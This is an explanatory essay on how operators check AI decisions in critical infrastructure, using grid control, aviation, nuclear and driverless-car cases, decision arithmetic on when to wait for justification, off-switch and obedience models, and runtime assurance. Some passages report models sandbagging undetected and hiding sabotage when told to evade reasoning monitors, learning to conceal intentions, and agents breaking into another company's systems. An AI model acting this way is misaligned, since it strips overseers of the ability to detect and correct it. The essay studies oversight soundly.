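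- **Reasons made up afterwards.** The model settles on an answer and then writes plausible reasons for it. Hint tests look for this.
- **Text as scaffolding.** Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers alter or cut the text and see whether the answer suffers as it should.
- **Hidden codes.** The exact choice or order of words carries information that a human reader can't see. Researchers reword the text and see whether the model does worse.

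Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading American developers reports a full set of these tests.

In 2025 the outlook seemed fairly good. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured whether a person could follow a model's chain of thought and whether it contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Several frontier models scored highly on difficult questions. The researchers presented this as a measure of normal behaviour, not of models trying to evade a reader.

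OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information, and the model had more control over what it wrote. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes. Although the model was harder to monitor, OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions.

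According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind has made a similar admission about Gemini 4 Argon, although it describes the model's reasoning as still legible and informative. One cause may be that newer models can do more without written reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete a much larger range of tasks this way. A model might still need to write out its reasoning during a long search through switching combinations, but not when choosing between two listed remedies. The operator would then learn less from the text beside that choice.

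Training can make explanations less likely to expose errors. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the reasoning teaches a model to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. A control room could cause this by accident. If operators mark an agent down whenever it writes "this reading looks odd but I will use it", later versions may leave the sentence out.

Written reasoning can reveal serious misconduct even when it is imperfect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running. An agent pursuing a complicated plan has a lot to work out, and much of that may end up in the text.

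Whether the reasoning text helps also depends on the fault. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a benchmark on which monitoring worked better when the planted influence shaped the intermediate steps than when it mainly affected the final answer. By that logic, a broken meter that enters an overload calculation should be easier to find in an agent's reasoning than a slight bias towards cheap remedies at the end. The paper also cites an evaluation in which the usefulness of reasoning text for predicting correctness varied substantially with how capable the reader was and how much of the original question the reader could see. An operator should therefore be able to see the agent's instructions and readings alongside its reasoning.

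### Predicting what the system will do next

Faithfulness has another test, which asks whether an explanation helps someone predict the system's behaviour in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 language models short descriptions, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Five other models then predicted the judgement on a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

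(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 per cent. All 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. An owner who asks a second, stronger language model to explain the first one's decision may get a more polished account that is less useful for predicting the first one's behaviour.

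Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, a model had to choose whether a vehicle should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that it preferred not to take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

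Engineers could use the same test on a grid assistant. Suppose it recommends cutting power to one of two equally large districts and explains that this takes fewer switching actions. The engineers can swap the descriptions of the two districts, leave the number of actions for each option unchanged, and run the assistant again. If it still chooses the same district, which now takes more actions to cut off, its explanation was false. The test takes seconds and doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about how the assistant reached its recommendation.

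But an operator can predict a system's decisions without knowing whether they are right. If she has learned exactly how an assistant treats a falling wind forecast, she can predict its mistakes as well as its successes, and she will recognise the mistakes only if she knows better herself.

### When an explanation only persuades

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested people as well as language models. Explanations made the participants better at predicting a model's answer to an altered question. They also made participants less likely to assume the model would repeat its first answer, particularly when that answer had been wrong. The participants also became more confident. Some extra confidence is reasonable because their accuracy improved, but an operator may also become more confident when an explanation hasn't improved her judgement.

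Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite evidence to the contrary. An explanation can reduce this bias by giving the operator something to check, or increase it by making bad advice sound reasonable. The average effect on performance does not always show which of these has happened.

Suppose that without an explanation, the operator follows the assistant in 70 per cent of their disagreements, whether the assistant is right or wrong. A persuasive explanation raises this to 90 per cent in both cases. With a checkable explanation, she follows the assistant 90 per cent of the time when it is right but only 30 per cent when it is wrong. The table gives the number of wrong actions in 10,000 decisions, assuming independent errors and the accuracy figures used earlier.

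| | Normal conditions (assistant 99%, operator 95%) | Storm (assistant 80%, operator 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 500 | 500 |
| Assistant alone | 100 | 2,000 |
| Both, no explanation | 220 | 1,550 |
| Both, persuasive explanation | 140 | 1,850 |
| Both, checkable explanation | 83 | 710 |

In normal conditions, the persuasive explanation leads the operator to accept more of the assistant's mistakes, 86 instead of 67. Total wrong actions still fall by more than a third, but only because the assistant is usually right and she now rejects fewer good recommendations. Researchers testing the explanation in these conditions would probably report a success. In the storm, the same explanation leads to 300 more wrong actions.

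The combined total of 140 is also worse than the assistant's total alone. In normal conditions, only the checkable explanation makes the pair do better than either member alone. To find out whether explanations expose errors, an owner should therefore put known errors into the trial and count how many the operators catch with and without the explanation.

Asking people which explanations they like won't show whether explanations expose a system's errors. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that gave the purpose of an action. In the larger study, the researchers thought participants may have preferred those explanations because they were longer and more detailed.

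### Cheaper to check than to redo

The numbers for the checkable explanation apply only if the operator checks it. She is more likely to check if doing so takes much less effort than solving the problem herself.

A substation with two busbars and eight lines has 128 possible arrangements. Finding one that relieves the overload could mean testing many of them, but once the assistant has proposed an arrangement and predicted the flows, the operator only has to simulate that one. If the prediction is wrong, the simulation shows it in seconds, and the operator doesn't have to trust the assistant.

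Suppose the assistant's output also includes the claim that no other arrangement would be safer. To confirm this, someone would have to check every other arrangement, which is the work the assistant was meant to save. The operator can reasonably treat the claim as unproven and check only whether the split is good enough.

A paragraph explaining how the assistant balanced cost, wind and line loading is even harder to check. The operator would have to work out how she would have balanced them herself, which means redoing the task. With two minutes left to shift generation, she will probably either trust the paragraph or ignore it.

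### Controllers and their own solutions

The most direct evidence on advice that looks unfamiliar comes from air traffic control. Controllers keep aircraft apart by changing their heading, speed or height, and two competent controllers may solve the same conflict differently. Researchers call the match between a machine's solution and a controller's own approach strategic conformance.

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) tested how 16 professional air traffic controllers responded to suggestions they believed came from automation. According to Leonardo Times, a student aerospace magazine from Delft, the researchers recorded how each controller solved a set of conflicts, and later showed them the same conflicts with suggested solutions. Half the suggestions were the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's different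 but workable ones. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster.

TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports that the controllers also rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own earlier decisions, or 23.8 per cent. One possible reason is that people solve the same problem differently on different days. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, studied that possibility with 14 controllers, along with bias against a machine source and the way the display presented the solution. Whatever the cause, an operator's refusal is weak evidence that a recommendation is flawed.

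Faster acceptance isn't evidence of soundness either. Every suggestion in the 2013 experiment was workable, so the controllers had no bad advice to catch. They may have responded faster to familiar solutions because those were quicker to check, or because they checked them less. The effect is also uncertain in smaller groups. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016) tested nine trainees with two displays. They also accepted familiar solutions more often, and to a similar degree, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

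MAHALO, a later project with European Union funding, varied conformance and transparency together. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* sorts the possible systems into four types:

| | Controller doesn't understand why | Controller understands why |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice doesn't match the controller's approach** | "Stupid AI" | "Peculiar AI" |
| **Advice matches the controller's approach** | "Confusing AI" | "Perfect AI" |

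The scheme would class a well-explained busbar split as "peculiar". It describes advice that matches the controller's own choice as "the right thing" and advice that doesn't as "a strange thing", so it doesn't separately assess whether the advice is correct. A recommendation that repeated the controller's bad habit and explained it clearly would count as perfect, whereas a peculiar one would at least give her a reason to check it.

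*Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes the MAHALO trials, which involved 35 working controllers in two countries. The system's advice followed the individual controller's style, the group's average style, or a calculated optimum. The display showed a plain line for the aircraft's new course, a fuller diagram, or the diagram with text. The controllers were open to using the system but reluctant to act on its output without inspecting it first, according to *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service.

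That reluctance is worth protecting. An owner could make a grid assistant more popular by training it to imitate each operator, but it would then share more of their errors. However, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* notes that optimisation programs often produce routes that satisfy every constraint but look erratic, which lowers controllers' trust and makes the instructions harder to give by radio. Similarly, a switching plan that the operator can't describe clearly to a field crew has a defect, even if every line stays within its limits.

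### What the operator should ask for

CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to have operators request clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output. They also note that explanation tools exist mainly to help developers understand their systems, and call it "an open question" whether the techniques are adequate for operational technology (OT). The experiments above support that caution because most used exam questions or short case descriptions, and the air traffic trials measured acceptance more than error detection.

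An explanation of an unexpected decision is most useful when it gives the operator a specific claim to test. At the substation, the explanation could be that the assistant recommends the split only if the overloaded line carries more than 610 megawatts. Software can find this threshold by rerunning the assistant with different readings, so the figure comes from the model's behaviour rather than from an account of it. If the neighbouring meters imply that the line carries only 563 megawatts, the assistant's reason for the split no longer holds. The threshold applies only in conditions close to this evening's, but the operator is deciding under those conditions.

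A predicted flow is useful for the same reason, since she can compare it with the simulator's figure and later with the meter.

Attribution scores are better as leads than as evidence. A high score for one meter is a reason to check it first, but low scores for the others don't rule them out. Similar caution applies to written reasoning. A sentence showing that the agent has confused megawatts with kilowatts, or is trying to get around a limit, is a good reason to stop, even if the rest of the text is unreliable. The absence of such a sentence is little evidence that the decision was sound unless someone has measured how often that agent discloses its mistakes.

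None of these would reliably expose a wrong grid record that the assistant and the simulator both use. An explanation can still help if it states the recorded fact. An operator who reads that the split works "because line 7 is on busbar A" may remember that a crew moved line 7 last month. The assistant should list the few equipment facts its recommendation depends on, in words that let someone who knows the substation spot an error.

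## When does waiting for a justification do more harm than good?

Every check on the busbar split takes time. The operator at the substation can run hers because she has until 19:08 before she loses an option. For other decisions in critical infrastructure, the time available for checks ranges from a fraction of a second to months.

### Reading time and reaction time

Adults read ordinary prose at roughly four words a second, so a 60-word explanation takes about 15 seconds to read, and checking it against a meter takes longer. The figures below for relays, frequency response, dispatch and maintenance are typical orders of magnitude and vary between networks.

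| Task | Time available |
|---|---|
| Relay and breaker disconnect a faulty line | About a tenth of a second |
| Batteries and generators respond after a power station fails | About one second to half a minute |
| Aircraft avoid a collision | 35 seconds |
| Operator decides on the busbar split | 16 minutes |
| Operators schedule generation | Minutes to hours |
| Engineers plan maintenance | Weeks to months |

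Nobody can approve a relay's action in a tenth of a second, so the owner has to justify its settings before installing it. A maintenance planner almost always has time to study an odd recommendation thoroughly. The difficult tasks are those that allow more time than the relay's but less than the planner's.

Collision avoidance is the best documented of these cases. Airliners carry a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be closest to each other. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), when the aircraft are above 20,000 feet the system first warns of traffic 48 seconds before that point. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that the crew would be climbing or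 descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds of the advisory.

A crew that responds in time has 30 seconds left, during which the aircraft moves about 750 feet vertically. If the pilots spent the first 15 of those seconds reading a justification, it would move only about 375 feet.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near the German town of Überlingen. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both while also guiding a late arrival on another radar screen ten feet away. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and his telephone. A German controller saw the danger and tried three times to call him, but could not get through.

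| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 19 | He reports the other aircraft ahead and to the right, although it is approaching from the left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent while the controller is busy at the other screen |
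| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the system's "climb" advisory. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their own advisory and descended too.

The Tupolev's crew seemed to have good reason to trust the controller, who could see the whole airspace on radar. But he didn't know that the Boeing's crew had just received an instruction to descend. The two TCAS units had coordinated their advisories, and "climb" was right for the Tupolev largely because the Boeing would be descending. The pilots had no time to work this out in 36 seconds, though they could have learned it in a classroom years earlier.

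Both crews were following their training, according to the FAA. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller's instructions, while the Boeing operator's manual gave priority to the advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could be read as giving the controller priority in every case. Seventeen months earlier, a Japan Air Lines crew had also obeyed a controller's instruction to descend despite a "climb" advisory, while the other aircraft descended as its own advisory directed. The Japan Air Lines crew avoided a collision by diving at the last moment, and the dive seriously injured nine people.

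The rule already existed in training guidance from August 1997, which is reproduced in a letter from ICAO (2002), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Under that guidance, pilots were to follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller's instruction. After the collision, German investigators recommended writing that priority into the international rules. ICAO's council adopted an amendment on collision-avoidance procedures and training in March 2003, to apply from that November (ICAO, 2003).

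Under the amended ICAO procedures, pilots must respond to an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may disregard it only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence. Pilots can apply most of these exceptions in seconds because each has its own alarm. Controllers must not try to alter the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the original clearance.

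According to FlightGlobal, one reason to trust the machine first is that a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A bulletin from EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes a later conflict in which a controller told a Boeing 737 to climb but its advisory was to descend. Both crews followed their advisories, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. The conflict closely resembles the one at Überlingen, though a single encounter can't show how often the rule succeeds.

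TCAS has this priority because it performs a narrow task, its logic is published, and it went through years of trials. A new grid assistant has none of that, so an owner can't cite Überlingen as a reason to obey it. The case is better evidence that someone must decide in advance which instruction takes priority, because two crews can each follow a reasonable rule and still collide.

### The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island

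Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania had much more time, and they still stopped a correct automatic action. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure triggered emergency pumps, which added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. A few minutes later, an operator shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

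According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed. No instrument measured the water level around the reactor core, so the staff relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which was high and rising. Because they had learned not to let that tank fill completely, they cut the flow of water. The core overheated and partly melted, although the commission reports that the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

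Requiring permission before the pumps started would have made no sense, but it is harder to say what the operators should have needed before turning them down. The pumps had started because the pressure was low, yet the tank level was high, and someone needed to resolve that contradiction. A display showing the trigger ("started on low pressure") might have drawn attention to it, although the operators could already see the pressure falling and were facing a flood of alarms.

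They also had more than an hour before the water level fell below the top of the core. They could have left the pumps running while they investigated. This might have filled the tank and made the pressure harder to control, but that risk was much smaller than the risk of melting the core. An owner can therefore let an emergency action continue while the person who wants to interrupt it justifies doing so. This would be a bad rule for an action that does serious damage as it continues, such as pumping water into a building where people are trapped.

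### Waymo's confirmation requests

A review that normally takes seconds can take far longer when many systems request one at once. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune (2025) reported, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

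Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but they sometimes request confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during a power outage one Saturday. The outage caused a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told the cars to pull over.

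An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can build. Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day the cars send ten a minute and hardly wait. In a power cut they send 60 a minute, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A real queue would grow more slowly towards the end because waiting cars send no new requests, but those cars may be blocking junctions.

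Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days and found that they worked in smaller outages. The problem did not appear then because a queue forms only when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. A grid owner faces the same risk. In the storm example, disagreements between the assistant and the operator rose from 5.9 to 23 per cent of decisions, so reviewing every disagreement would require about four times as many reviews per decision, and there would also be more decisions to make.

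Waymo's remedy is to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes sense if a widespread power cut explains the dark signal and there is no other danger. But police officers were directing traffic that weekend, and a car that treats a dark junction as a four-way stop could misread one where an officer is in charge. Dropping the check removes the delay and whatever protection it gave, so the owner needs to know how many errors the check was catching.

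### A rule for deciding when to wait

The cost of a wrong action and the cost of delay can go into one comparison, with six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the unexpected action is wrong.
- *d* is the share of wrong actions that a review stops.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong action.
- *f* is the share of right actions that a review blocks, by mistake or by taking too long.
- *B* is the benefit of a right action.
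- *C* is any other cost of the delay.

Both *L* and *B* are relative to what would happen without the action, such as the result of the operator's usual remedy. If the system acts at once, the expected value is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

With a review first, it is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *C*

Subtracting the first from the second shows that the owner should require an advance justification when

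*p* · *d* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B* + *C*

The left side is the loss that the review prevents. The right side is the benefit it blocks, plus the cost of the delay.

Two hypothetical cases use *p* = 0.16, the probability calculated earlier that the assistant is wrong when it surprises the operator in normal conditions. In the first, the assistant proposes an unfamiliar switching pattern to save money on a quiet afternoon, and waiting for a justification does more good than harm. In the second, the grid is about to collapse and the assistant proposes shedding load, which means disconnecting some customers to keep the rest supplied. Waiting does more harm than good here, because the grid would collapse before anyone could finish a review and every correct action would be blocked.

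| | Routine switching | Emergency load shedding |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the action is wrong, *p* | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Share of wrong actions stopped, *d* | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss from a wrong action, *L* | £10 million | £5 million |
| Share of right actions blocked, *f* | 0.1 | 1 |
| Benefit of a right action, *B* | £20,000 | £500 million |
| Other cost of delay, *C* | £1,000 | 0 |
| Loss the review prevents | £960,000 | £480,000 |
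| Cost of the review | £2,680 | £420 million |
| Decision | Wait | Act |

The results differ so widely because the review puts at most a £20,000 saving at risk on a quiet afternoon, while in the emergency it means losing the grid. A better reviewer would not justify waiting in the emergency, because even one who stopped every wrong action would prevent an expected loss of only £800,000.

Even an instant check could do more harm than good if it blocked too many right actions. Suppose software could check the load shedding instantly and stop 60 per cent of wrong actions. It would be worth having only if it blocked fewer than about one right action in 900. The detectors in Bahi and Masrur's experiment raised false alarms on 1 per cent of sound messages. At that rate, an instant check that could block the action would cost £4.2 million on average and save £480,000.

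### The option of refusing

The rule compares acting now with acting after a review, but it omits the option of not taking the unexpected action at all. In the routine case, acting at once has an expected value of about minus £1.58 million. Acting after the review has an expected value of about minus £626,000, because 40 per cent of the wrong actions pass the review and each costs £10 million. Keeping the usual switching pattern costs nothing by comparison.

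These proposals would be worth considering only if the review stopped more than 99 per cent of wrong actions. An owner who knows the usual pattern works should therefore set a high standard for replacing it to save a little money, and treat an unconvincing justification as a reason to refuse.

Refusal is a much worse choice in an emergency, when the usual pattern is about to fail. This is one reason to be careful with the phrase "fail safe". A car that stops when in doubt is safe in a car park but may block an ambulance at a junction.

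### When nobody knows the probability

An owner will rarely know *p* to two decimal places. The 0.16 comes from invented accuracy rates, and the same arithmetic gave 0.83 for a severe storm. But the owner can calculate how far *p* would have to move to change the answer.

For routine switching, acting at once is better than waiting for a review only if fewer than about one in 2,000 unexpected actions is wrong. For load shedding, waiting is better only if more than 99.4 per cent are wrong. Engineers who disagree strongly about the assistant's accuracy can therefore still agree about both cases. The loss from unnecessary load shedding could also be much larger than £5 million without changing the decision to act at once. At *p* = 0.16, it would have to exceed about £4.4 billion before a review became the better choice.

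Whether to wait sometimes depends on *p*, the probability that the system's action is wrong. Suppose a wrong action costs £2 million and a right one is worth £500,000. A review stops 60 per cent of wrong actions but blocks 30 per cent of right ones, and the delay costs £50,000. Waiting and acting at once are then equally good on average when *p* is about 0.15. If *p* is 0.05, waiting costs £132,500 more than it saves. If it is 0.5, acting at once costs £475,000 more than waiting. An owner who finds these two values of *p* equally plausible should wait, because waiting unnecessarily would lose less than acting too soon.

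In such a case the quick tests are useful, even though none of them proves the action right, because a single result can settle whether to spend more time. For example, an alarm for unfamiliar inputs might raise *p* from 0.1 to 0.3, and a clean simulation might lower it to 0.02.

The owner has to do these calculations in advance, for a whole class of actions, because doing them during an emergency would cause delay. The result also depends on whose losses are counted. A grid company pays for a slow review and keeps much of the saving from efficient switching, while its customers bear most of the losses from a blackout. If the company enters only its own losses under *L*, the rule will favour acting too often, so a regulator could reasonably ask to see the figures.

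### Irreversible harm

Money is a poor measure of some losses. No payment restores a life, and a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. One response is to require AI systems to justify in advance any action that could cause irreversible harm, regardless of how much money is at stake.

A principle against irreversible harm works when only the action risks such harm. Routine switching that might destroy a transformer to save £20,000 should wait, and comparing how likely and how serious the harms of acting and waiting are gives the same answer. But at Überlingen and Three Mile Island, people did irreversible harm by rejecting an automatic response. When both acting and waiting could kill someone, the principle does not favour either, so the owner has to rely on that comparison.

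The principle matters when waiting would cause temporary harm but acting risks lasting damage. Suppose the assistant could avoid a short power cut to 5,000 homes by overloading a transformer for two hours. The cut would be unpleasant but temporary, while a failed transformer could leave the whole district short of capacity for a year. An owner might weigh the lasting loss at several times its cash value and wait for a justification, even though the cash values alone favour acting. How much extra weight to give that loss is a judgement about caution, which people should make openly before the software has to apply it.

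An AI system should have more freedom to take actions that people can undo, because *L* then covers only the harm done before somebody reverses the action. If someone is watching the meters and can close the breaker again, a wrong busbar split might do harm for a few minutes instead of a whole evening. Fixed limits on the software can also reduce *L* without adding delay. However, people have to notice that an action was wrong before they can reverse it. At Three Mile Island, the operators could have stopped the leak through the relief valve at any time by closing a backup valve, but they took more than two hours to do so.

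Waiting also becomes more harmful at particular moments, such as the substation operator's deadlines of 19:08 for shifting generation and 19:18 for the split. The right response to the same recommendation can therefore change from waiting to acting within 15 minutes, so the assistant should show her those deadlines.

### When a machine should defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a more abstract version of the problem, in which a robot decides whether to let a person overrule it. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action has a value *U* to the human, which the robot can only estimate, and switching off is worth zero.

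Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*. The robot's gain from deferring is

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

where E means the average over the robot's uncertainty. The first term is the value of waiting for the human, and the second is the value of the robot's best choice without her. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative. Her decision gives the robot useful information, and it loses nothing by waiting for it.

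The decision rule above is closely related. Suppose the action is worth *B* with probability 1 − *p* and −*L* with probability *p*, and is worth taking on average. The formula then becomes

Δ = *p* · *d* · *L* − (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B*

which is the rule without *C*. The game's payoffs include no charge for waiting and its human answers in time, so a perfect human makes deference free. In the load-shedding case she would arrive after the collapse. The result is a good argument for building systems that accept correction, but it can't show that they should always stop and ask.

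It also depends on the quality of the human's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For an adult who sometimes errs, they assume that mistakes are more common when little is at stake:

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

A larger β means a less reliable human. She still allows an action about 12 per cent of the time when it would leave her worse off by twice β, and less than 1 per cent of the time when it would leave her worse off by five times β. The operators at Three Mile Island don't fit this pattern, because they relied on misleading instruments and made a serious mistake when the stakes were high.

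Whether waiting helps also depends on how uncertain the robot is. In the model, a robot that is sure of the action's value gains nothing from a fallible human's opinion and has a reason to bypass her. Making the robot more uncertain strengthens its reason to defer but, past a certain point, makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is a concern for a substation with 128 possible arrangements.

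Later work supports this pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same fine balance between a robot too certain to accept correction and one too hesitant to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational, but if she is less rational, it keeps the switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences. This gives a grid owner reason to distrust an assistant that reports near-certainty about everything.

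*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes a series of orders from a human who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot doesn't know her preferences and learns about them from her orders. Its obedience is the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage" is the extra value it gains over a robot that always obeys.

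If the human is imperfect and the robot's model of her is correct, the best robot does at least as well as the obedient one at every step, and better overall. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best choice. A less reliable human gives the robot more chances to improve on her orders, but the robot also learns more slowly, because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

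The result can reverse when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. A robot that was missing some of those features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than one that always obeyed. A grid assistant whose objective omits hospitals has the first problem, and may confidently reject an operator's order that makes sense only when hospitals are considered.

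They also propose a test for missing features, meaning things the human cares about that the robot's model leaves out. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each, works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence of the human's preferences. One type of learning robot should nearly always agree with the human at that stage, so if it often disagrees, its model is probably missing a feature and it should keep obeying. A control room could adapt the idea by running a new assistant alongside its operators and treating frequent early disagreement as a fault to investigate before granting the assistant discretion.

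Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually judge when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now. Their main model treats each decision as independent of the last, but on a grid, one switching action changes the options for the next. The model also has no deadline, and neither does the off-switch game.

In both models, the human's advantage is that she knows what she wants. But control room disputes are often about facts, and the software can have better information about those. The Zurich controller was trying to keep the two aircraft apart, which is also what TCAS is designed to do, but TCAS had better information about where they were going. People can decide in advance which district should lose power first, and an assistant should defer to them on that. But software can measure whether the grid's frequency is collapsing and respond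 before an operator has read the alarm.

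## Can limits on what a system may do replace explanations?

When software has to respond faster than a person can read, the owner must decide in advance what it may do. One proposal is to set safety limits, which are fixed bounds on the system's states or actions, enforced by other equipment. Within these limits the system may choose its own actions, including unexpected ones, without explaining them, but it needs permission to go outside them.

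After major surgery, a patient can press a button for more morphine without explaining why, and the pump has to stay safe even if she presses it too often. Lui Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) uses this example to show that a safe system can include a part nobody can verify, in this case the patient.

### Leaving room to recover

Checking that the equipment is within its limits now isn't enough, because it may already be too late to keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. The paper therefore distinguishes allowed states, in which nothing has gone wrong yet, from safe states, in which the controls can still keep it that way.

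Runtime assurance is a family of methods that enforce this distinction while a system is running. Its best-known design, the Simplex architecture, works in four steps:

1. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor reads the state of the plant and predicts where the action could lead.
3. If a fallback controller could still recover from there, the action goes ahead.
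4. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over. It is simpler than the untrusted controller, and engineers have tested it thoroughly or proved that it works.

*Certified Control* (2021) calls the states from which the fallback can always recover the "recovery region". The edge of that region is the switching point.

Limits on a system's actions can be enforced without knowing whether a proposed action is a good one. A program can quickly check that a list is in order, but it often can't check whether a command to a machine is correct. Sha argues that the command is still safe to carry out if the resulting state is within the stability margin. His example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight-control software and a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the range that the older laws could handle while it flies under the newer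 software.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted "recover" over the radio three times. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, an automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could do this using only the aircraft's trajectory, without an explanation of why the pilot had stopped flying.

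### A water tank with a nine-metre limit

Suppose the water in a town's tank must never rise above 9 metres. An AI system controls the inlet valve and tries to fill the tank when electricity for pumping is cheap. With the valve open, the level rises by at most 0.2 metres a minute. The valve takes 2 minutes to close, and a monitor checks the level once a minute.

The fallback controller does nothing except close the valve. The level could rise by 0.4 metres while the valve closes, which suggests taking over at 8.6 metres. But the monitor might check just before the level reaches 8.6 and not check again for a minute, so it has to allow for another 0.2 metres:

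takeover level = limit − fastest rise × (closing time + time between checks)

= 9 − 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 8.4 metres

| Minute | Level | If the monitor waits one more minute, the level could reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.35 m | 8.95 m | The AI system stays in control |
| 1 | 8.55 m | 9.15 m | The fallback starts closing the valve |
| 3 | At most 8.95 m | – | The valve is shut |

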